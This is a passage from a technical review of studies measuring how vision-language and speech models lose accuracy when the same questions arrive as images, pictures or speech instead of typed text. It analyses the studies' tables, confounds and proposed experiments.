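| GPT-5.2 | 51.92 | 77.25 | 70.47 | −25.33 | 6.78 | −18.55 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.71 | 76.14 | 70.05 | −38.43 | 6.09 | −32.34 |
| InternVL3-8B | 44.02 | 54.43 | 62.57 | −10.41 | −8.14 | −18.55 |

The total gaps are negative because all three models did better with images than with text. GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-VL-32B also did 6 to 7 points better on real pages than on rendered ones, as the familiarity explanation predicts. Sun and colleagues attribute the gains over text to the realistic look of the pages, not to the image modality itself. But GPT-5.2 gained 18.55 points from plain renderings, nearly three quarters of its gain from real pages, so the realistic look can explain only the remaining quarter.

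If the renderings contain only the papers' text, the figures and tables on real pages can't explain the gain from renderings either. Something, such as the difficulty of handling a whole paper in one prompt, may have lowered the scores for typed text, but the experiment doesn't identify it.

The appendix also seems to contain errors. With everything in the image, InternVL3-8B scored higher on rendered pages than on real ones, possibly because two columns are swapped. On real pages, it scored 69.36% with the instruction typed and 54.43% with everything in the image. On rendered pages, the typed instruction gave the lower score, 44.64% compared with 62.57%. Swapping the rendered scores changes this model's F − U from −8.14 to +9.79, but GPT-5.2's only from 6.78 to 6.37. The table above omits Qwen2.5-VL-7B because its score for rendered pages, 24.26, also appears in the appendix under a different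 metric.

The advantage of real pages nearly disappears on the full set of QASPER questions. For GPT-5.2 and both Qwen models, it is below 1 point if the table is read as printed, and between 1 and 4 points if the columns are swapped.

SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, gives less support to the familiarity explanation. Wikipedia pages are probably common in training data, yet five of six models scored lower on screenshots of them than on typed text. GPT-5.2 fell from 97.50% to a reported 71.69%, but the second figure is probably a mistake. It also appears under the other metric, and it isn't a multiple of 0.5, as the average should be on a test of 100 questions each worth 0, 0.5 or 1 point. With the instruction typed and the passage in a screenshot, GPT-5.2 scored 85.5%, still 12 points below its score on typed text.

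However, the screenshots don't exactly match the typed passages. Some cut off part of the page, and in one published example the Wikipedia article is worded differently from the SQuAD passage. Sun and colleagues say that rendered versions of SQuAD gave lower scores than the screenshots, but the appendix leaves those columns blank, so nobody can calculate how much of this gap comes from the unfamiliar look and how much from the modality.

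### Seven models and five input modes

QASPER and SQuAD were two of seven benchmarks. For the other five, Sun and colleagues made their own images of the questions, using black text on a white canvas of 1280 by 720 pixels. They tested seven models in five input modes. In the first two, the input was either all typed or all in the image. In the third, the instruction was typed and the problem was in the image. In the last two, the model was asked to transcribe the image and then solve the problem, either in a single response or in two passes, with only its own transcription visible in the second pass.

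These are the scores on GSM8K, in percent:

| Model | All typed | All in image | Typed instruction, problem in image | Transcribe and solve in one response | Transcribe, then solve separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 85.1 | 77.9 | 68.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.2 | 87.6 | 94.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1 | 94.9 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6 | 30.7 | 39.6 | 18.0 | 94.8 |
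| InternVL3-8B | 78.0 | 42.5 | 49.5 | 0.0 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.5 | 24.8 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 20.2 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.8 | 8.1 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 55.1 |

The top three models scored almost as well when the whole problem was shown as an image. Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B scored much worse with images than with text, and the last two models did badly with both. Image input therefore doesn't cause failure by itself, although it might in combination with a particular model's training. Gaps were smaller on most other tests, usually 1 to 8 points on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

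Qwen3-VL-8B solved 94.8% of the arithmetic problems from its own transcriptions, made in a separate pass, so it could read the text in the images. Across models and tests, the transcription error rate correlated only weakly with accuracy (about −0.24 when errors were counted by word).

Transcribing the image in a separate pass can also lose information. On HumanEval, a test of writing Python code, three models scored zero after transcribing. Sun and colleagues suggest the transcriptions lost the indentation that Python depends on. In *VISTA-Bench*, a separate program transcribed the images. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 59.1% with the original text, 52.3% with images and 56.0% with text from the best transcription program. With a weaker program, it scored 33.2%.

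The remaining 3.1 points more likely come from transcription errors or lost formatting, because the model received the transcribed questions as text. The paper instead treats these points as a sign of a deeper difference between text and images. It is also unclear why transcription recovered 3.7 points, because transcription changes the modality, removes the unfamiliar look and has a different program read the image, all at once.

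### Answers without reasoning

Qwen3-VL-8B could read the problems and solve them as text, but it failed on the images. Sun and colleagues point to the length of its responses to explain the failure. It wrote an average of 618 characters when the input was typed and 32 when it was an image. Pixtral-12B's responses shrank from 115 characters to 23.

Sun and colleagues also sorted 4,195 wrong answers into categories. GPT-5.2 proposed the categories, people reviewed each proposed change, and a person grouped the results. Calculation errors made up 11.1% of errors on typed text and 16.7% on images, while formatting errors rose from 5.9% to 8.0%. The shares of factual errors and faulty reasoning hardly changed. Sun and colleagues concluded that image input leaves a model's knowledge and logic intact but makes the model less likely to work through a problem.

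These shares can't establish that conclusion, because they don't show how often each kind of error occurs. Qwen3-VL-8B got 6.4% of GSM8K problems wrong as text and 69.3% as images. If faulty reasoning caused the same share of errors in both, it would have caused about eleven times as many errors on images. Under the sorting instructions, the classifier also had to count any error involving numbers as a calculation error. A bare "12" in answer to Marissa's problem would count as one, although nobody can see how the model arrived at it.

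The sorting was only moderately reliable. On 50 errors, agreement between people and GPT-5.2 was 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between factual errors and faulty reasoning was the most disputed.

The difference in response length is more convincing, but shorter responses and wrong answers could have a common cause. If unfamiliar letters give the language model poor features, it may both calculate badly and write less. The prompt is another possible cause. It allowed only the final answer between a pair of tags. The model could still show its working before the tags, but it could easily interpret the instruction as a request for the answer alone.

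### Asking fifteen models to reason step by step

van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, tested 15 models and asked them to think step by step in every mode. Each question came as typed text, as an image, and in a mixed form that was part text and part image. The questions came from MMLU, from a set of school science questions, and from GSM-Symbolic, which varies the names and numbers in GSM8K problems. The main results included only questions that the model had transcribed perfectly, ignoring punctuation and symbols.

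Two of the models also appear in the study by Sun and colleagues. The table compares their accuracy on arithmetic problems in the two studies, in percent:

| Model | Instruction | Typed | Image | Part typed, part image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Put the answer in tags | 19.5 | 24.8 | 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Think step by step | 84.4 | 82.1 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Put the answer in tags | 95.1 | 94.9 | 4.5 |
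| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Think step by step | 93.6 | 93.0 | 93.1 |

The problems are similar but not identical, and the mixed versions divide the content differently, but a 65-point difference for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on typed text is far too large to be explained by the choice of problems. The request for a tagged answer probably suppressed the model's reasoning in both modalities. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, it suppressed reasoning only when typed above an image. That model's score fell from 94.9% to 4.5% although the problem was in an image both times, so neither the image channel nor the look of the problem explains the drop.

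The same request probably explains why Pixtral scored only 3.8% on typed problems. It solved 55.1% from its own transcriptions, which can't contain more information than the originals, so something in the second prompt most likely led it to write more.

Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B, the two models that failed badly on fully rendered arithmetic, were not among the 15. Sun and colleagues recommend asking models to reason when the input is an image, but they didn't test this, so we don't know whether asking Qwen3-VL-8B to reason would have raised its score of 30.7%. A prompt test in *VISTA-Bench* doesn't settle this, because its "step-by-step" prompt told the model to reason internally and leave the reasoning out of its response.

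Van Sprang and colleagues measured consistency, the share of questions on which a model gave the same answer whether the question came as text, an image or a mix of both. Consistency ranged from 6.6% for DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny to 90.7% for GPT-5-mini. Even GPT-5-mini failed in at least one format on 8.7% of the questions it could solve in another.

Low consistency can have causes other than the modality. DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny solved only 15.5% of the arithmetic problems as typed text, and a model that gives three different wrong answers counts as inconsistent. Testing two typed wordings of each question would have provided a useful baseline, since Hua and colleagues found that answers can also change between typed templates.

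To rule out memorised questions, van Sprang and colleagues generated 150 new systems of equations using only digits, basic operators and the letters A to E. Nearly all the models transcribed them perfectly. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 96.7% with text and 97.3% with images, while Qwen2.5-VL-32B fell from 87.2% to 75.2%. Six of the 15 models scored higher with images on these equations, although van Sprang and colleagues conclude that models are inherently better with text. Using new equations also doesn't remove differences in exposure, since models have probably seen many more typed equations than pictures of equations.

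Telling models to transcribe the image and then solve the problem in the same response also gave mixed results. It raised Qwen2.5-VL-32B's score on the new equations by about 10 points but cut the small InternVL3-2B's score from 33.3% to 9.3%. Transcribing adds a second task, so a lower score doesn't mean the model couldn't read the image.

### Why the studies disagree about fonts

Sun and colleagues compared their default font with inverted colours, a monospaced font and a decorative script. Changing the font shifted accuracy by up to 47 percentage points, and the script lowered it the most. Van Sprang and colleagues compared a standard font, a typewriter font and a cursive one on 1,085 MMLU questions and found no clear effect. For most models, accuracy differed by no more than 2 points.

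Van Sprang and colleagues' transcription filter explains the difference in results better than the choice of metric does. If a cursive font makes some questions unreadable, the filter removes exactly the questions where the font caused errors. Sun and colleagues suggest that the results differ because they measured accuracy while van Sprang and colleagues measured consistency, but van Sprang and colleagues also found no clear effect on accuracy.

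Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves 80% of the questions it transcribes correctly and 20% of the others. It transcribes 95% of questions in a plain font and 60% in a cursive one. Its accuracy on all questions is

- plain font: 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 20% = 77%
- cursive font: 0.60 × 80% + 0.40 × 20% = 56%

The font lowers accuracy by 21 points overall. Among correctly transcribed questions, accuracy is 80% in both fonts. Keeping only those questions helps show whether the font still matters once the model has read the words, but it can't measure the font's total effect.

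The step-by-step prompts could also have hidden an effect. If an unusual font makes a model more likely to skip its reasoning, asking for reasoning would prevent that. The two studies also used different cursive fonts, and some can be much easier to read than others. Researchers could find out which difference matters by testing the same fonts with and without the filter, and with both kinds of prompt.

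Sun and colleagues attribute the font effect to pretraining data, where they say the monospaced font and inverted colours are common and handwriting is not. They did not count fonts in any model's training data, so this explanation is circular. PDF files usually record the names of their fonts, so researchers could roughly count the fonts in an open collection. They could then test models on a rare font that people read easily and a common one that people find difficult. If rarity causes the errors, models should make more of them on the rare font.

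A rare look may not always hurt performance. Van Sprang and colleagues found that most models did better with red or yellow text than with black, which is surely the most common colour for text on a page. This evidence is weak because they divided the questions among six colours, leaving only about 180 for each.

Lowering the resolution has a different effect because it can remove information. Most models in the study by Sun and colleagues stayed accurate at half the original resolution, but their accuracy dropped quickly below that. InternVL3.5-8B, which has a component for adapting to resolution, was unaffected. In the study by Van Sprang and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 transcribed 94.3% of the sharpest images perfectly but only 57.4% of the smallest, and its consistency fell from 76.3% to 53.6%. The researchers had checked that people could still read the smallest images, so an image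 that a person can read may still not give a model enough detail.

These choices can change the size of a model's reported gap. GPT-5.2 fell from 83.2% to 70.2% on the text-only questions in *VISTA-Bench*, which come from MMLU. Sun and colleagues found a drop of only 1.4 points on the full MMLU. They used one clean rendering, while *VISTA-Bench* set 37% of its questions in 9-point type and 32% in Brush Script. The different questions and prompts may also have contributed. The *VISTA-Bench* images were readable, since Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview lost only 1.6 points on the whole benchmark, compared with 11.7 for GPT-5.2.

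### Training a model on its own typed reasoning

Sun and colleagues then tried to restore the missing reasoning by training. They had Qwen3-VL-8B solve GSM8K's training problems as typed text and kept the solutions that reached the correct answer. They then fine-tuned the model to write each of these solutions from an image of the problem. Training used about 7,000 examples and took two hours on one processor. It updated a small set of added weights in the language model and left the image encoder unchanged.

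Accuracy on images of new problems rose from 30.71% to 92.72%, and accuracy on typed problems rose from 93.56% to 94.09%. This reduced the gap between them from 62.85 points to 1.37. The same method reduced InternVL3-8B's gap from 35.48 points to 0.16.

Since the solutions came from the model itself, training probably didn't teach it new arithmetic. Keeping the wrong solutions lowered accuracy on images by only 1.29 points when Sun and colleagues trained both the encoder and the language model. The model seems to have learned mostly how to respond to images.

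They also varied which part of the model they trained:

| Part trained | Typed problems | Problems as images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.56% | 30.71% |
| Language model | 94.09% | 92.72% |
| Image encoder | 93.25% | 85.29% |
| Both | 93.30% | 92.57% |

Training only the encoder closed most of the gap. The encoder may have learned to produce clearer features, or features that more often lead the language model to write out its reasoning. The result therefore doesn't rule out trouble reading the text as a partial cause of the original failure.

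The gain carried over to other questions. Training Qwen3-VL-8B on MMLU instead shrank its gap on GSM8K from 62.85 points to 8.57. But the training and test images had the same look, so the model could have benefited from practice with that look as well as practice in reasoning about images.

Sun and colleagues say that training on final answers alone would be insufficient, but they don't report results for a model trained that way on the same images. If such a model improved as much as theirs, seeing more of those images would be enough to explain the gain. If it stayed near 30%, the written reasoning would be the likely cause. Testing both models in a font absent from training would also show whether the new way of responding depends on a familiar look. Each of the reported results comes from a single training run.

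### A learned habit or a modality effect?

A model may give short answers to questions about images because the answers in its training examples were short. People who write questions about images usually record the answer, such as the number of bars in a chart, without the counting that led to it. The training data then contains many images and many worked solutions, but few images paired with worked solutions. This coverage gap is in the combination of input and output, so showing text in a familiar font would not close it.

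Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Vision Language Model Chain-of-thought Reasoning*, tested how such training affects a small open model. They took 193,000 image questions with short answers and had GPT-4o write reasoning that led to each answer. They then trained versions of the model on the short answers, the reasoning or both. A baseline version learned only the two response formats, from about 450 examples. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks:

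| Training | Prompt asks for a short answer | Prompt asks for reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Formats only | 65.5% | 62.7% |
| Short answers | 71.1% | 65.6% |
| Reasoning | 69.7% | 73.2% |
| Both | 72.8% | 74.4% |

Training on short answers improved the model's score by only 2.9 points when it answered with reasoning, while training on reasoning improved that score by 10.5 points. Training on text-only reasoning didn't transfer well to images either. On a visual math test, the model scored 44.9% after training on image-based math. Adding 50,000 or 100,000 text-only problems with reasoning to the training data resulted in scores between 44.9% and 46.3%, while adding chart questions with reasoning raised the score to 50.4%.

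These results fit the idea that a model learns how to respond to images separately from how it responds to text, but they don't show that short-answer data caused Qwen3-VL-8B's failure. Zhang and colleagues used an older model, had no typed versions of the image questions, and told the model in each prompt whether to reason. They therefore measured how well it reasoned on request, while Qwen3-VL-8B failed to reason when the prompt didn't ask it to.

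The differences between models also favour a learned habit. GPT-5.2, InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B did not fail on the rendered arithmetic, whereas we would expect most models to fail if images themselves discouraged reasoning. InternVL3-8B lost 35 points on it, while its successor, InternVL3.5-8B, lost none. The developers changed both the design and the training, so this comparison can't identify which change mattered.

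Other results suggest that modality can matter even when a model reads the text correctly. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome (2026)* studies cases where the information given to a model conflicts with other knowledge. The models transcribed passages shown as images almost perfectly but used them differently from typed passages. Changing the image's overall look had little effect, while highlighting the words that contained the answer had a larger effect. This is better evidence of a modality effect than a drop in accuracy on a single rendering, but the models could still have learned in training to treat text in images differently.

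*Optical Reasoning* (2026) presented the reasoning itself as an image. For several combinations of model and benchmark, this worked as well as typed reasoning or better, with similar numbers of tokens. So models can make good use of text in images, at least when the reasoning steps are supplied to them.

An experiment that could decide between habit and modality would start with one model before it had learned to answer questions about images. Researchers would make four copies and train each on the same problems, as text and as images, but vary which modality came with written reasoning:

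| | Images with short answers | Images with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Text with short answers** | Copy A | Copy B |
| **Text with reasoning** | Copy C | Copy D |

If short answers are a learned habit, copy C should reason about text and answer images briefly, while copy B should do the reverse. If image input itself shortens reasoning, images should get shorter responses than text even in copy D, and copy B's results should not be the exact reverse of copy C's. The prompts would have to leave response length open. The researchers would also need to match the amount of training, since worked solutions contain many more tokens than short answers.

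They could then test copy D on text in a font that none of the copies had seen. If it wrote out its reasoning but misread the numbers, the unfamiliar look would be affecting its reading. If it went back to short answers, the look would be affecting whether it reasons at all.

As a smaller test, someone with an open model and no budget for training can begin the model's response to the image with a neutral phrase, such as "Let's work through this step by step", and let the model continue. If Qwen3-VL-8B then solved Marissa's problem and most others like it, the images must already have given it enough information. If it copied the 12 miles correctly, wrote out the steps and still failed, missing reasoning could not fully explain the failure.

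## Pictures in place of words, and speech in place of text

An image of a typed sentence still contains the sentence's words, but if a photograph of playing cards replaces the word "cards", the model first has to recognise what the picture shows. *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this lowers accuracy. The study replaced some words in multiple-choice questions from MMLU with pictures and left the rest of each sentence as typed text.

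### Building the picture questions

Gemini 2.0 Flash picked words that a picture could stand for, such as "aces" or "gas tank", and a Gemini image generator drew them. Gemini 2.0 Flash then checked that each picture preserved the meaning of its sentence. A question stayed in the set only if the model answered it correctly as typed and incorrectly with the chosen words deleted. Marissa's problem would probably fail this filter if the chosen word were "trail", because the answer is 6 with or without it. Finally, the model replaced each picture with a typed caption and had to answer correctly again. This left 1,516 questions with 6,946 pictures, or about 4.6 per question.

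All 42 models that Hua, Bishop and colleagues tested did worse with pictures. The loss ranged from 4.2 to 47.4 points and averaged 19.6. Gemini 3 Flash had the smallest loss and scored 88.4% with pictures, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher, at 92.6%, despite losing 5.7 points.

### What each control excludes

Nine of the models also took two control versions of the test. These are their scores, in percent:

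| Model | Typed text | Typed text plus blank images | Images of the written words | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.4 | 98.3 | 97.6 | 92.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0 | 98.1 | 97.6 | 90.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.5 | 93.5 | 91.7 | 88.4 |
| InternVL3-78B | 94.3 | 93.8 | 87.3 | 68.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5 | 92.3 | 90.6 | 76.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 88.9 | 89.0 | 87.6 | 78.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 70.7 | 71.4 | 69.0 | 52.3 |
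| LLaVA-OV-7B | 71.0 | 70.2 | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| InternVL3-1B | 50.2 | 49.3 | 29.7 | 28.4 |

The blank images rule out longer input as the cause of the loss. Pictures take up many more tokens than the words they replace, but adding blank images of the same size to the typed question changed accuracy by no more than 1 point. The blank images came before the question, though, so this control doesn't show whether images in the middle of a sentence lower accuracy.

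The images of written words do test that, because each one replaced the typed word. They also send the word through the image encoder. Seven models lost only 0.4 to 7.0 points with these images, or 5% to 27% of their total loss with pictures. Most of their loss appeared only when they had to recognise a thing instead of reading its name. The other two models scored about 30% on images of words, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Their scores had little room to fall when pictures replaced those images, so their results are a poor measure of how well they recognise pictures.

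The third control compared generated pictures with pictures retrieved from the web, on 376 questions for which both were available. Accuracy was 4.6 points higher on average with the generated pictures, which Hua, Bishop and colleagues attribute to distracting details in the web pictures. Web pictures are probably closer to most pretraining data than generated ones. If an unfamiliar look were the main cause of the loss of accuracy, accuracy should have been higher with the web pictures, although the distracting details could have hidden a small benefit from familiarity.

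Eight of the models also had scores on SEAM, which presents problems in chess, chemistry, music and graph theory both as text and as images. Their losses on the two tests were uncorrelated, whereas a general effect of image input should make the same models lose accuracy on both. InternVL2.5-8B, for example, lost 37.4 points with pictures in place of words, but did 1.3 points better with images than with text on SEAM.

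### Selected questions and ambiguous pictures

Keeping only questions that a model answered correctly as text can create a gap between its text and picture scores. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly in either form, then on the questions kept, it scores 100% on the text versions and about 50% on the picture versions, although the two are equally hard. Hua, Bishop and colleagues left Gemini 2.0 Flash out of the comparison, but other models probably find many of the same questions easy, so some bias may remain. The caption filter has the opposite effect, because it removes questions whose pictures Gemini couldn't describe well enough.

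They also rebuilt the set using GPT-5-mini as the filter. The gap grew for eight of the nine models, and their ranking stayed the same, which shows that the ranking doesn't depend on which model does the filtering. The rebuilt set doesn't test the selection rule, because GPT-5-mini also had to answer the typed version correctly. The stronger models lost little on images of written words, which used the same selected questions, so selection probably explains only a small part of their loss with pictures. A direct test of the rule would keep questions that the filtering model answered correctly in either form.

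The average loss of 19.6 points also applies only to questions in which the replaced words matter. The loss on ordinary questions would probably be smaller.

A picture can also be ambiguous where a word isn't. A picture of a robin could mean "robin", "bird" or "winter". Two people tried to identify 213 of the pictures, choosing from four options for each picture, and got 92.0% and 89.2% right. The paper calls this a conservative measure, but also says the wrong options were generally easy to rule out, which would make the scores too high. Even at these rates, a person would misidentify at least one picture in 34% to 44% of questions with five pictures, if errors were independent. The rest of the sentence would often make the meaning clear, but nobody tested people on the picture questions, so we don't know how many points they would lose.

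Typed captions could help distinguish failures caused by ambiguity from those caused by poor recognition. If a model fails with the picture but succeeds with a caption that describes only what is visible, ambiguity is unlikely to be the cause. Hua, Bishop and colleagues used captions only for filtering.

### Reasoning models and practice with pictures

Reasoning models lost 10.1 points on average and the others lost 25.5. The reasoning group includes many of the strongest models, so a fairer comparison is between two versions of one model. Qwen3-VL-4B lost 18.4 points in its ordinary version and 10.9 in its reasoning version, and the 8B model lost 21.1 and 12.0. Prompting the ordinary versions to reason step by step increased the 4B model's loss by about 3 points and reduced the 8B model's by about as much. Skipped reasoning seems to explain little of this loss, though it may explain much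 of Qwen3-VL-8B's failure on rendered arithmetic.

Hua, Bishop and colleagues then tested whether training on such examples narrows the gap. They replaced words with pictures in 116,722 training examples, kept the answers unchanged and added the examples to the post-training of Qwen2-VL-7B. A control model trained on the same examples as plain text. The gap was 23.2 points without the extra examples, 26.8 with the text version and 16.7 with the picture version. In a smaller experiment with InternVL3-8B, the gap also narrowed, mainly because the score with pictures rose from 43.8% to 51.8%.

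The control had the same questions and answers, so practice with the subject matter can't explain the improvement. The image encoder stayed frozen, so its features must already have contained information that the model had not been using well. These results support the explanation that pretraining included too few examples of pictures and text combined in this way, since few ordinary documents use a picture in place of a noun. But most of the performance gap remained, and the experiment didn't measure how often such sentences occurred in pretraining.

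The kind of image used in training also mattered. Training on pictures of things raised accuracy on the picture questions from 44.7% to 51.3%, while training on images of single words lowered it to 43.9%. Training on pictures of things also raised accuracy in reading word images, from 90.0% to 92.0%, although the paper says that training helps only with the same kind of image.

### Why speech might be harder than text

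Most speech models start as text models. Developers add an encoder that turns sound into vectors and then continue training on speech. The resulting model may do worse on a spoken question than on a typed one for several reasons:

- Speech takes more tokens. Marissa's problem takes about 20 seconds to read aloud. At the rates in Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), *Why Do Speech Language Models Fail to Generate Semantically Coherent Outputs?*, this is about 90 text tokens or 1,000 speech tokens.
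- Each speech token covers only a fiftieth of a second, so the meaning of a word is spread thinly over many tokens.
- The same word sounds different from one speaker to the next.
- The model may not connect the sound of a word with what it learned from the written word, which researchers call weak alignment.
- Training on speech may make the model forget some of what it learned from text.
- The speech data may be smaller than the text data or cover fewer subjects.

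### Forgetting and weak alignment

Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Modality Gap*, measured forgetting separately. They turned four text models into eight speech models, training either all the weights or a small set of added ones. The speech models scored an average of 8.79 points lower than the original text models on typed questions, and another 16.46 points lower on spoken questions. Forgetting therefore accounted for about a third of the total loss.

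A smaller gap between text and speech isn't always an improvement. When Xiang and colleagues trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, the gap was 10.9 points, compared with 19.0 when they trained only the added weights. The gap was smaller because the model with all its weights trained had forgotten more, and it scored worse on both spoken questions (48.3 against 51.0) and typed ones (59.2 against 70.0).

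Models whose internal vectors for speech and text were more similar tended to have smaller gaps. Similarity and accuracy on speech both rise during training, so this correlation doesn't show that one causes the other. Xiang and colleagues therefore changed the speech vectors directly. They turned either the three worst-aligned vectors or all the matched ones to point in the same direction as the vectors for the typed words. These are the scores on one set of questions, in percent:

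| Model and weights trained | Typed | Spoken | Three vectors turned | All matched vectors turned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, all | 43.6 | 33.5 | 38.5 | 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, added only | 47.9 | 38.9 | 40.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all | 41.1 | 36.5 | 32.9 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, added only | 53.2 | 45.8 | 49.2 | 47.7 |

The paper reports relative gains of 7.52% and 4.19% for the two models with added weights, equal to 3.4 and 1.6 points. Changing the vectors' lengths instead of their directions lowered accuracy in seven of eight cases.

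The improvements are weak evidence that poor alignment caused the errors, because the new directions came from the typed question. In one example, the model had mistaken the spoken word "Brittany" for "Britain", and the change corrected the error. The change may have worked by improving the alignment or by supplying the correct word from the typed question.

### What a finished model can't show

In *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that speech spreads information too thinly across tokens. Qwen2.5-Omni correctly answered 72.7% of a set of reasoning questions when they were given as text and 59.9% when they were given as speech. In a separate test, they counted how many tokens received 90% of the attention in the model's late layers, and the median count was 3.74 times as high for speech as for text.

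Playing the recordings 1.2 times as fast corrected 61 of the 178 answers that had been right when the input was text but wrong when it was speech. Overall accuracy rose by only 2.2 points, so the faster recordings must also have caused new errors.

A model may spread its attention more thinly because the input is long or because it had little practice reasoning about speech. A finished model would look the same in either case. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge this and say that finding the original cause requires models trained on matched data. If several models learn from the same recordings in different forms, a difference in subject coverage can't explain why one does worse.

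### The same recordings in different forms

Wang and colleagues ran such an experiment with about 50,000 hours of read speech. They trained a separate 1.1-billion-parameter model from scratch on each of several forms of the data, including transcripts, phones (the individual sounds of a language) and speech tokens. They then tested how often each model preferred a real word to an invented one, a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one, and a sensible continuation of a story to a poor one. Guessing would score 50% on each test.

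| Form of the data | Tokens per second | Real words | Grammar | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript, in word pieces | 4.5 | 85.1% | 74.9% | 73.6% |
| Transcript, in letters | 14.5 | 85.6% | 73.3% | 66.0% |
| Phones | 10.0 | 85.8% | 74.5% | 66.6% |
| Phones, repeated for as long as they last | 50.0 | 85.5% | 66.2% | 58.3% |
| Speech tokens | 50.0 | 50.8% | 57.3% | 52.9% |

Replacing letters with phones made little difference. Repeating the phones lowered scores by about 8 points on grammar and on stories, due to some combination of longer sequences and varying durations. With speech tokens, the model did little better than guessing on real words. Wang and colleagues attribute this to differences in voice and pronunciation, though speech tokens may also blur differences between sounds that phones keep distinct.

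Thin coverage could still contribute even when the recordings, and therefore the content, are the same. The word "trail" is the same string every time it appears in a transcript, but each speaker produces a different sequence of speech tokens. Any one sequence therefore appears much less often in the speech training data than the written word does in the transcripts.

Chou, Zhou and Livescu (2026), in *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models*, trained text-only, speech-text and speech-only versions of a small model. They used three collections of roughly 10,000 hours each. The speech-text version writes text slightly ahead of the speech it generates. Each version continued three-second prompts, a program transcribed any speech, and Olmo 3 calculated the perplexity of the result. They use low perplexity as a rough sign of coherence. With prompts similar to the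 training data, the perplexities were:

| Training data | Text only | Speech-text | Speech only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic readings of web text | 31.4 | 48.3 | 230.4 |
| Varied real recordings | 30.2 | 53.0 | 186.5 |
| Audiobooks | 36.2 | 62.3 | 160.9 |

The speech-only model received the same content but produced much less coherent continuations. Adding text closed most of the gap, which suggests that the recordings contained enough content but the model learned it poorly from sound. Local patterns of phones were almost equally realistic with and without text, so the difficulty was mostly with meaning.

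The speech-only model improved slowly with more speech. Increasing its training data from 10,000 to 45,000 hours lowered its perplexity on the varied recordings from 182 to 149. Llama-Mimi, a much larger speech-only model trained on 240,000 hours, reached 53, about the same as the small speech-text model. A larger model and more speech data can therefore make up for much of the missing text, although this comparison doesn't separate their effects.

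All three versions started from a model pretrained on text, which gave the text-only version an advantage that matching the later training data could not remove. Transcription errors may also have raised the perplexity of the spoken continuations.

### Subjects missing from speech data

In *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs*, Cuervo, Seto and colleagues (2025) tested subject coverage more directly by sorting a text collection and two speech collections into 64 subject areas. The text covered a wide range, while the speech was concentrated in a few areas.

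They then trained a model on about 142,000 hours of natural speech, teaching it to predict the same next words as the original text model did from the transcript. They looked for subjects on which the two still disagreed most and added synthetic speech about them, equal to 1% of the natural speech. A control model got the same amount of synthetic speech on randomly chosen subjects. These are the scores on spoken questions, in percent:

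| Test | Natural speech only | Random subjects added | Chosen subjects added |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 65.5 | 71.9 | 76.7 |
| MMSU (broad knowledge) | 47.3 | 49.5 | 52.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 75.6 | 78.9 | 79.9 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a scene) | 68.8 | 68.6 | 68.7 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 78.3 | 78.1 | 78.1 |

The improvement came on tests with technical vocabulary, which is probably less common in recorded conversations and audiobooks. Both additions used the same synthetic voice, so training on that voice can't explain why the chosen subjects helped more than random ones. This is good evidence that part of the gap came from missing combinations of subject and modality. The original text model had already learned much of the science, but the speech model's audio training data contained little of it. However, Cuervo and colleagues chose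 the subjects by disagreement rather than rarity, so some may have been difficult for another reason, such as technical words that are hard to make out.

Changing the form of the input can also narrow the gap. In *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) built a model that receives a transcript and a single vector summarising how the speaker sounded. They trained the language model on only about 1,000 hours of audio, and the average gap fell to 0.7 points. On harder mathematics it was 5.0 points, compared with 19.7 for Qwen2.5-Omni. A transcript is shorter than speech, less diluted and more familiar to a text model, and this result doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

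### Synthetic voices

Much of this research uses synthetic speech, which raises the same problem as rendered text. A program reads every question at an even pace, without background noise or hesitation, often in one voice. A model may do badly because that voice is unfamiliar, or well because its developers trained it on speech from the same program. A difference between a model's scores on typed text and synthetic speech can therefore reflect its familiarity with the voice as well as the change from text to speech.

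Synthetic speech also still differs audibly from human speech. In *The State Of TTS* (2025), listeners judged about 74% of real recordings to be human, and the paper concludes that no synthetic speech is yet truly indistinguishable from human recordings.

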